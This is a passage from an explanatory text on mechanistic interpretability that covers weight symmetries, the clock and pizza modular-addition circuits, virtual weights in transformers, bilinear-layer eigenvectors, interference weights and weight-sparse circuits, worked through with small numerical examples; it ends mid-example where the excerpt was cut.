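The 20 colour networks that O'Brien and Opie trained were almost perfectly accurate, yet their hidden weights hardly correlated, and many of Townsend's fan-ins didn't look like any colour. Weights can differ this much for several unrelated reasons. Some differences are only in how the units are numbered or the weights are scaled, some remain from the random initial weights, and some mean that two networks reach the same answer through different steps. A theory in which weights represent things by resembling them has to treat these cases differently.

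### Reordering and rescaling units

The hidden weight matrix of the absolute-difference network has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping the two hidden units swaps these rows, which changes the sign of every entry. The entries of the old and new matrices therefore have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible, but the network gives the same output for every input. A change to the weights that never affects the output is called a weight symmetry.

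Any layer of ordinary units allows reordering, as long as each unit's outgoing weights move with it. Five hidden units have 120 possible orders and 25 have about 1.6 × 10²⁵. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a one-line proof. If the matrix P puts the hidden units in a new order and Pᵀ puts them back, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

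The first step works because f acts on each sum separately, so reordering before applying f gives the same result as reordering after.

ReLU units also allow rescaling. Doubling the fan-in (1, −1) to (2, −2) doubles the unit's activation, and halving its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5 cancels the change. On the input (3, 1), the unit's activation is 4 instead of 2, but the output is still 2. Any positive factor works if the unit's bias is scaled by the same factor. A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged but sets negative sums to 0. Reversing the signs of the first unit's fan-in and outgoing weight would give both hidden units the fan-in (−1, 1) and outgoing weights of −1 and 1, so they would cancel and the output would always be 0.

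With tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a unit with the fan-in (1, −1) and outgoing weight 1 does the same job as one with the fan-in (−1, 1) and outgoing weight −1. With the sigmoid, the next layer's bias must also change, because a sigmoid unit's activation for −z is 1 minus its activation for z. In either kind of network, a fan-in shaped like an upside-down red spectrum can do the same job as one shaped like the red spectrum.

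*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys proofs about whether any other changes to the weights always preserve a network's outputs. Under certain conditions, which have to exclude idle units, two feedforward tanh networks that differ by more than reordering and sign reversals must give different outputs for some input. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes that always preserve the outputs, unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary. The absolute-difference network is an exception because both its hidden units switch where the two inputs are equal.

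### Spare units

The absolute-difference network gives the same answers if we add a hidden unit with the fan-in (7, 2) and an outgoing weight of 0. Its answers also stay the same if we split a unit into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's, or add two identical units with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, because their contributions cancel. A wide network can therefore contain fan-ins of any shape that don't affect its answers. This may be why some of the fan-ins in the 25-unit colour networks looked odd, but confirming it would require checking their outgoing weights.

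Spare and rescaled units also affect comparisons between activations. Suppose we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The hidden point for the input (3, 1) moves from (2, 0) to (20, 0), while the points for (1, 3) and (5, 5) stay at (0, 2) and (0, 0). Laakso and Cottrell's method gives the old and new versions a similarity of only 0.50, although they compute the same function.

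*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by the dot products between their hidden patterns. It proves that as a ReLU network gets wider, weight symmetries allow a larger range of similarity scores with any fixed reference, until the range reaches limits that do not depend on what the network computes. Something about training must therefore have favoured the similar arrangements that Townsend found among colour networks, because doing the same task does not guarantee them.

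One candidate is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the versions of a ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same arrangement of hidden patterns, whatever their width. Idle units disappear because their weights add to the sum without contributing to the output.

### Linear stretches and attention

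In the earlier colour example, network A's fan-ins are copies of the red and blue spectra, and network B's are their sum and difference. If no activation function follows, the next layer can undo this change completely. A unit that computes the red sum minus the blue sum needs weights of (1, −1) from A's hidden units, or (0, 1) from B's.

Two linear layers keep the same combined effect if any invertible matrix M changes W₁ to MW₁ and W₂ to W₂M⁻¹, because (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁. An activation function between them usually prevents this. Mixing two sums before ReLU changes which inputs produce zeros, and the next layer can't recover the values that ReLU set to zero.

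Language models have linear stretches of this kind inside their attention layers. The query matrix turns the list of numbers at one position into a query, and the key matrix turns the list at another position into a key. The dot product of the query and the key helps set how much the first position draws on the second. If the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), the dot product is 6 + 4 = 10. Adding the second query entry to the first and subtracting the first key entry from the second gives (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the dot product is still 10. Adding the second row of the query matrix to its first row and subtracting the first row of the key matrix from its second row makes the same change for every input, so the weights change while every dot product stays the same.

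According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), the loss depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. With queries of 64 numbers, M has 4,096 entries to choose, so we can learn very little from a single row of the query matrix. The matrices that carry information between positions can be changed in the same way. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, for a common type of attention and under some technical assumptions, these changes account for every set of weights that computes the same function. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which leaves fewer choices of M.

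### Directions that training leaves alone

In the earlier unit whose two inputs were always equal, the difference between the weights kept its random starting value. Much the same happens along any direction in which the inputs barely vary. Let u be such a direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, so that u · w is the amount of the fan-in w that lies along u. Each training step subtracts ηδs from the fan-in, where s is the current input, so

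u · (new w) = u · (old w) − ηδ(u · s)

If u · s is close to zero for every input, the fan-in keeps nearly all of its starting value along u. If u · s is large but always the same, training changes the weights along u, but the change only acts as an extra bias.

When spectra are smooth, training barely corrects the weights along jagged directions. For example, suppose a unit with no activation function receives values at two neighbouring wavelengths, which are (0.60, 0.61) and (0.61, 0.60) equally often, and the loss is half the squared error. On average, each step reduces the remaining weight error along u by a fraction equal to η times the mean of (u · s)². This mean is 0.73 along the direction in which both weights rise together, and 0.00005 along the one in which one weight rises as the other falls. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps correct the sum of the two weights almost completely, but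 even a thousand steps remove only about 0.5% of the error in their difference.

Parkkinen and colleagues described Munsell cards with eight characteristic curves, so training changes a fan-in little along the other 53 of its 61 directions. If the starting weights are independent and equally variable, those 53 directions account for an average of 87% of the starting fan-in's squared length. That is enough to explain the erratic shapes among Townsend's fan-ins, but this explanation is inferred from the algebra and needs testing. If it is right, retraining with starting values a tenth of the size should make the jagged part of each fan-in about a tenth as large, and deleting that part from a trained network should hardly affect its accuracy on ordinary cards. If the jagged part stayed the same size after retraining, it must have come from training rather than from the starting weights.

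These leftovers are "data-dependent symmetries", Zhao and colleagues' term for changes that preserve the outputs on some inputs but can alter them on others. They are not weight symmetries in the strict sense. Two networks that agree on every card could give quite different results for a spectrum with a sharp spike, unlike any in training.

### Fan-ins that encode contrasts

Even a fan-in with no trace of its random start may not resemble any typical input. Each hidden unit in the absolute-difference network is unaffected by adding the same amount to both inputs, which is possible only because one of its weights is negative. The fan-in (1, −1) is half of (3, 1) minus (1, 3), so it resembles the difference between those inputs more than it resembles either one. Similarly, the difference between the red and yellow spectra had little of the red spectrum's shape.

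Networks that do clock arithmetic provide a clearer case. They learn modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by some number n, as a 12-hour clock turns 10 + 3 into 1. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the weights from the numbers to a first-layer unit closely follow a cosine wave. For n = 12 and a wave that goes once around the clock, the weights for 0 to 6 could be 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.87 and −1, and those for 7 to 11 would rise back to 0.87. The unit contrasts numbers near 0 with numbers near 6.

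The wave matches the order of the numbers around the clock. When each number enters such a network as a list with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, the inputs don't contain that order, because any two of these lists are equally far apart. The network therefore has to learn it from the answers. A single fan-in can't capture the order, because its wave gives 1 and 11 the same weight, and only a unit with a shifted wave can tell them apart. This is a better example of structural resemblance than most of the colour fan-ins, but the resemblance is to relations between numbers. The wave doesn't look like a typical input or like the average input, which is flat.

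### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is also the best-known test of whether networks learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (networks built from attention and feed-forward layers) to add numbers modulo 59. In many of them, the lists of numbers representing 0 to 58 lay on circles. On such a circle, the number a has the angle θ_a = 2πka/59, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets the angle between consecutive numbers.

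In the "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, the network adds the angles of a and b. This requires multiplication, because cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from the input by amounts that also depend on the input. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is correct.

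The "pizza" algorithm works inside the circle. The network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint for 0 + 1 is at 15 degrees and the midpoint for 6 + 7 is at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Both sums are 1, and every other pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network therefore needs to find the line and ignore which side the point is on. Absolute values can do that, and pairs of ReLU units can compute them, just as in the absolute-difference network. The score for c is approximately

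|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so this method can't tell them apart. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy, while keeping three gave 91.4%.

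Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which could only combine the two numbers in fixed proportions. After they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The score for the right answer also depended much more on the gap between a and b than with ordinary attention. As they gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour. But only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks used circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

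McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each unit responds to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and combining a few circles leaves only one answer. This is a looser version of an old result in arithmetic, that the remainders after dividing a number from 0 to 11 by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. They accept that different circuits can carry out these steps, just as two programs can use the same search method with different data structures.

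In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also dispute the difference between the circuits. They examined first-layer units that shared a frequency in the original clock and pizza networks. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in these units' sums, and the points formed the same disc. Two dimensions are enough if each unit's sum is cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ), with the same shift φ for both numbers, because the sum is then a mixture of cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These two quantities give the pizza midpoint multiplied by 2. The researchers found the same pattern across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the pure clock does not arise in practice. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, form a doughnut shape in four dimensions, and flattening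 that shape gives the disc.

These results show that the two kinds of network have something in common, but some differences remain. Ordinary-attention and constant-attention networks have different average scores on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, although neither measure always separates them. A few units in the ordinary-attention networks also have a clock-like component. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a short statement by the same group, reports pizza-like units in the first layer of both designs and clock-like interactions later in the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the clock and the pizza as evidence of multiple solutions, and also cites the proposal that unifies them.

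Networks that share this algorithm can have very different weights because they use different frequencies. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59, so a network that uses three has 3,654 possible sets. A unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies and usually ends with one. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) explains how this happens in a two-layer network. A frequency grows in one set of weights in proportion to its strength in the others, so a small early lead compounds until the fastest-growing frequency dominates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to a lottery and show that the units then combine their noisy answers in something like a majority vote. The frequencies a network uses also determine which pairs of numbers are nearly opposite on each circle.

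### Notation or mechanism

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts all the weight settings that compute the same function into one equivalence class. Networks in the same class can differ in more than notation, as the following example shows. A network has three ReLU units, with incoming weights of (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 1. When neither input is negative, it computes the absolute difference between them. On (3, 1), for example, it computes 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. Adding two more units, with incoming weights of (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, makes it correct for negative inputs as well.

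The symmetries that Theiss and colleagues catalogue connect this five-unit network to the original one, yet the two work differently. Each hidden unit in the original handles the case where one particular input is larger, so if we remove it, the network still gives the right answer when the other input is larger. Removing the (1, −1) unit from the new network leaves the second input minus the first, and no single removal from this network has the same effect as removing a unit from the original. Weight decay would favour the original, because its squared weights add up to 6 and the new network's add up to 14.

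A better test is whether we can match the parts of two networks so that removing matching parts always has the same effect. ReLU networks that differ only in the order and scale of their units pass this test, as do tanh networks that differ only by reversed signs. Networks that use different bases in a linear section also pass, as long as we match directions instead of single units. These are different ways of writing the same computation, so what the weights represent should not depend on them.

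O'Brien and Opie's account handles reordering and positive rescaling well, because neither changes the shape of any fan-in. Sign reversal is harder because it turns a red-shaped fan-in upside down, so the account also has to include the outgoing weight. In a linear stretch, the account would have to apply to the combined effect of the layers. If single fan-ins represented the content there, network A would represent red and blue while network B, which can do exactly the same work, would not. Methods that undo symmetries before comparing networks can help with all of these problems, but they can't make a contrast look like a typical input.

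A fair test of resemblance would ignore whatever remains in the weights from the random start, since it is neither notation nor a mechanism for the task. The test would do this by comparing neurons' incoming weights only along directions in which the training data vary. Where the mechanisms differ, a defender of resemblance can say that the two networks represent different things about the same task. If so, a network with a single pizza circle should be least reliable on pairs nearly opposite on that circle, and we can tell from its weights which pairs those are.

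## Reading a computation directly from the weights

In a network that does clock arithmetic, the weights into a first-layer unit trace a wave, which we can recognise because we know which number each input stands for. Deeper in a network, nobody knows in advance what the units respond to, so a weight of 0.7 between two of them means very little. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to working out what a compiled program does. The weights are like the program's instructions, but an instruction to add two stored values doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the values stand for.

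Voss and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. To label a unit, they generate an image that activates it strongly. Once they have labeled the units at both ends of a connection, they can start to interpret its weight. For example, one unit responds to cars, and its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its view and wheel detectors in the lower part. They usually look only at a unit's largest weights because there are too many small ones to examine, and they say they don't know how much the small ones matter.

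### Multiplying weights along a path

The units we can label are often several layers apart. Voss and colleagues connect them by multiplying the weight matrices along the path. Each of the resulting "expanded weights" combines the effects of one unit on another through all the units in between. The multiplication is exact only if there are no activation functions between the layers. When there are some, Voss and colleagues ignore each function or replace it with the closest linear one.

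One unit in InceptionV1 responds to patches that are black and white in the centre. Its strongest connections come from units that distinguish black and white from colour, but it is hard to tell from those connections alone what they compute together. The expanded weights from one layer further back show more clearly that the connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

Expanded weights can mislead when a computation depends on the activation function. For the absolute-difference network they are (0, 0), because the output's slopes are (1, −1) when the first input is larger and (−1, 1) when the second is, and the two cases cancel. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites these units in some contexts and inhibits them in others, but neither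 effect appears in the expanded weights. Looking at the slopes on particular images would separate the cases, but the explanation would then depend on the choice of images as well as the weights.

### Attention as two products

Multiplying weights works better in the attention layers of a language model. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total at each position, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Later layers read the same total, so multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the direct connection between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call these products virtual weights in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

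An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel, and each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. Let x be the list of numbers at the current position and y the list at an earlier one. The head gives the earlier position a score:

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

A function called softmax then turns the scores for all the available positions into shares that add up to 1. For each of those positions, the head adds this to the current one:

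share × (W_O W_V)y

The product W_QᵀW_K determines where an attention head takes information from, and W_O W_V determines what it copies. Single rows of the query matrix are uninformative because they depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Neither product depends on that choice, because a change of basis alters the two matrices in each product in ways that cancel.

Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers that had attention layers and no feed-forward ones. In a model with one layer, an embedding matrix W_E turns each token into its starting list, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. Including these two matrices gives tables whose rows and columns are tokens, so both ends of every entry already have labels:

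| Product | What an entry measures |
|---|---|
| W_U W_E | How much the current token directly raises a next token's score |
| W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E | How strongly a head draws on an earlier token from the current one |
| W_U W_O W_V W_E | How much an earlier token raises a next token's score if the head draws on it |

The tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must draw on "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table can link "in" specifically to "mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

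Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, meaning that drawing on a token raised that token's score. Elhage and colleagues detected this with eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a list of numbers v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. In the table for what a head copies, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

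With two layers, heads can work together. In one common arrangement, a first-layer head carries information about each token to the position after it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, uses that information in its keys to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. This lets the model complete a rare two-token surname the second time it appears. Induction heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, and both of their weight products had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they work this way.

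These tables are exact, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the one-layer model has no algorithmic mystery left, although nobody could hold all of it in mind. Their method also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights, because the activation function in those layers prevents reducing them to similar tables.

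### Layers that multiply

A bilinear layer avoids this obstacle by replacing the activation function with multiplication. Each hidden unit has two fan-ins, w and v, and its activation is the product of two weighted sums, (w · x)(v · x). Doubling the input makes the activation four times as large, so the layer is nonlinear and can compute functions that a linear layer can't.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of inputs, and the term in xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient wᵢvⱼ. If B is the square table of these coefficients, then

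(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀBx

An expression of this kind is called a quadratic form. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of hidden units, so its table is the same weighted sum of their tables. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect this sum.

The table contains some redundancy, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number and only the total of their two coefficients matters. Replacing both coefficients with their average makes the table symmetric. A symmetric table has real eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on that we can choose to have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The output is then

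xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The layer measures how much of that pattern the input contains, squares the result, and adds or subtracts the square according to the sign of the eigenvalue.

The simplest useful example is a unit that multiplies its two inputs. Its fan-ins are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so B has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which become (0, ½) and (½, 0) after averaging. This table turns (1, 1) into (½, ½) and (1, −1) into (−½, ½), so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Dividing each eigenvector by √2 gives it length 1, and the formula becomes

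x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the input (3, 1), this is 4 − 1 = 3. For (3, 0), both terms are 2.25 and cancel, so the unit is active only if both inputs are active.

A unit whose fan-ins are both (1, −1) computes (x₁ − x₂)², the square of the absolute difference. Its table has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The eigenvector shows that the unit responds to the difference between the inputs, which was hard to see in the expanded weights of the absolute-difference network. Because the unit squares this difference, it doesn't matter which input is larger.

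### Eigenvectors for images

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with one bilinear layer on small images of handwritten digits and clothes. They used the weights to compute a matrix for each class, then drew its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues generally detected signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

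Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between networks of the same size, depending on the size. In contrast, correlations between the raw weights of O'Brien and Opie's colour networks were scattered around zero. A description that ignores the order of the units can therefore reveal similarities that a comparison of raw weights misses.

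Some of the patterns look like whole digits, but this depended on how Pearce and colleagues trained the network, so it may not mean that weights resemble the task. Adding more noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits, while without noise they concentrated on stray pixels. For clothes, the leading patterns were mostly edges (contrasts between neighbouring areas), such as the gap between trouser legs, and didn't look like typical garments.

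Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that should make the network misread other digits as a 3, without running it on any images. Adding these patterns to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did. In another test, the task was to classify whether an image was similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed exactly this similarity. Other researchers had needed several methods and some hints to solve the same puzzle, but they had to work with an ordinary network, while Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one.

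### Eigenvectors in language models

To read a layer deep inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues needed labelled directions for its inputs and outputs, which they got from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they picked out a feature that becomes active on words like "not" and makes positive words like "good" more likely. The feature responds to two kinds of input feature in combination, one for negation and one that makes negative words like "bad" more likely, but only weakly to either alone.

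This is similar to the x₁x₂ example. Two eigenvalues stand out in the feature's table, 0.62 and −0.66. An input of only one kind activates both eigenvectors about equally, and because the eigenvalues have opposite signs, their contributions nearly cancel. Using only these two eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

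They chose that example because it was clear, but they also checked many features in three models with up to 16 layers. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only the inputs on which each feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, so the leading patterns summarize the layer well but can't replace it.

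The method works only for bilinear layers, which most current models don't have. Bilinear layers seem to perform almost as well as standard ones. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, they reached the same loss in the same training time and a marginally higher loss on the same amount of data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that further training can convert an existing language model to bilinear layers. It also notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each list has 512 numbers and there are six layers, there are 512⁶ eigenvectors, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, far too many to look at.

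*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses attention layers that also work by multiplication, so a whole transformer becomes one large polynomial. The method works through the layers one at a time to avoid writing out the polynomial's full table. The paper uses it to compare networks, not to describe what a single network computes.

Eigenvectors must also lie at right angles to one another, even if the patterns a network uses do not. Pearce and colleagues expect this to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

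### Connections that do no useful work

Labelling units with features brings back the accidental connections that Olah and colleagues found between unrelated features. These connections come from feature superposition, in which features have overlapping directions so that a layer can encode more features than it has units.

Suppose a network has to copy three features to three ReLU outputs through a hidden layer with only two units. It can represent the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If these vectors are the columns of W, the weights from features to outputs are the entries of WᵀW. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output and −½ to each of the others. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the ReLUs receive (1, −½, −½) and correctly output (1, 0, 0). When features 1 and 2 are both active, the ReLUs receive (½, ½, −1) and output (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).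 If the features rarely occur together, this error may be worth accepting to fit in a third feature.

Olah and colleagues call weights like these −½s interference weights, and consider two ways to define them. One is to compare the network's weights with the weights it would have if it had room for every feature, which here would be 0 instead of −½. The other is to remove a weight and see whether the loss rises. Removing the weight from feature 1 to output 2 would correct that output when both features are active and change nothing when only feature 1 is active, so the weight is harmful by this definition. But the network can't change this weight separately, because it comes from the angle between two directions that also serve other purposes.

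Interference weights aren't always small enough to ignore. Olah and colleagues built a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful connections between different features. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding every weight below some threshold would have lost useful connections and kept harmful ones. Testing each weight by removing it works better but isn't practical for a large model, because tens of millions of features have hundreds of trillions of possible connections.

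Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer transformer. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN", the last token in that string, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a mislabelled feature can't explain it. The weight does little damage because other parts of the model almost always outweigh it.

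They then replaced the model's feed-forward layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the connections among all the tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% that had the least effect on the model's predictions raised its loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead worked much less well.

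Even so, the remaining description was far too long. A random sample suggested that tens of percent of the virtual weights were helpful, which would leave tens of millions to interpret in a model much smaller than GPT-2. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description, and that ranking the weights better would not solve the problem.

### Training with very few connections

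Another approach is to train a model to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

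They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every unit outside the circuit stayed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Fixing only the circuit's units at their averages severely damaged performance on the task.

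The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in the first feed-forward layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's activation in its keys, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second's in its values, so it copies whether that mark was single or double. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore hopeful that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task.

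Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, which nobody had used to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them, although their weights were quite different.

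Having fewer connections makes a model of the same total size less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

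They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

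A small circuit may not accurately describe the model. Turner, Wu and Batson cite a 2026 replication in which Jacob Drori found that circuits in sparse models could be small and easy to interpret but unfaithful to what the model computes. Gao and colleagues had already warned that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. They then tested the best rule on new text. To pass, the rule had to apply to at most half of the text and account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and the places it excluded could account for at most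 25%.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The exact percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking of the four models with every rule-writing model they tried. The rules can refer only to particular tokens and their neighbours, so the test misses any weight whose role depends on meaning. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

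Even with these limits, the rules can add detail that activations alone do not show. One unit in the sparse code model responds mainly to numbers, so its activations suggest the label "detects digits". The rules for its nine non-zero incoming weights show that some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits.

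## Splitting the weights into parts that do separate jobs

A rule about a single weight helps only if that weight does a separate job. In the matrix that stored two input-output pairs, no weight did a separate job, but the matrix was the sum of two simpler matrices, one for each pair. Parameter decomposition means looking for such a sum in a trained network. Bushnaq and colleagues first found one for an entire small language model in April 2026.

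### Parts that read one direction and write another

The part that stored the first pair had the rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Applying it to an input is the same as taking the dot product of the input with (½, ½) and multiplying (3, 1) by the result. The part measures how much of one direction the input contains and writes that much of another direction. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. If v is the direction it reads and u is the direction it writes, the matrix is uvᵀ, and a weight matrix W splits into C parts like this:

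W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Δ is what remains of the weight matrix after subtracting the parts. The two-pair matrix has u₁ = (3, 1), v₁ = (½, ½), u₂ = (1, 3), v₂ = (½, −½) and Δ = 0.

The same matrix also splits by columns into one part that reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 2) and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, −1). On the input (1, 1), the first split needs only one part, while the column split needs both. The inputs the task uses therefore determine which split explains each answer with fewer parts.

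There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which a network with overlapping features may need.

### Why any combination must be removable

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which parts an input needs, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network alongside the parts to predict this. It takes in the model's activations and gives every part an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each token. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay, while removing all or any fraction of a part with an importance of 0 should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

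It isn't enough to remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, and its training inputs are 1 and 3. Someone splits its one weight into A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2, then marks A as the only part needed for the input 1 and B as the only part needed for the input 3. On the input 1, the outputs are:

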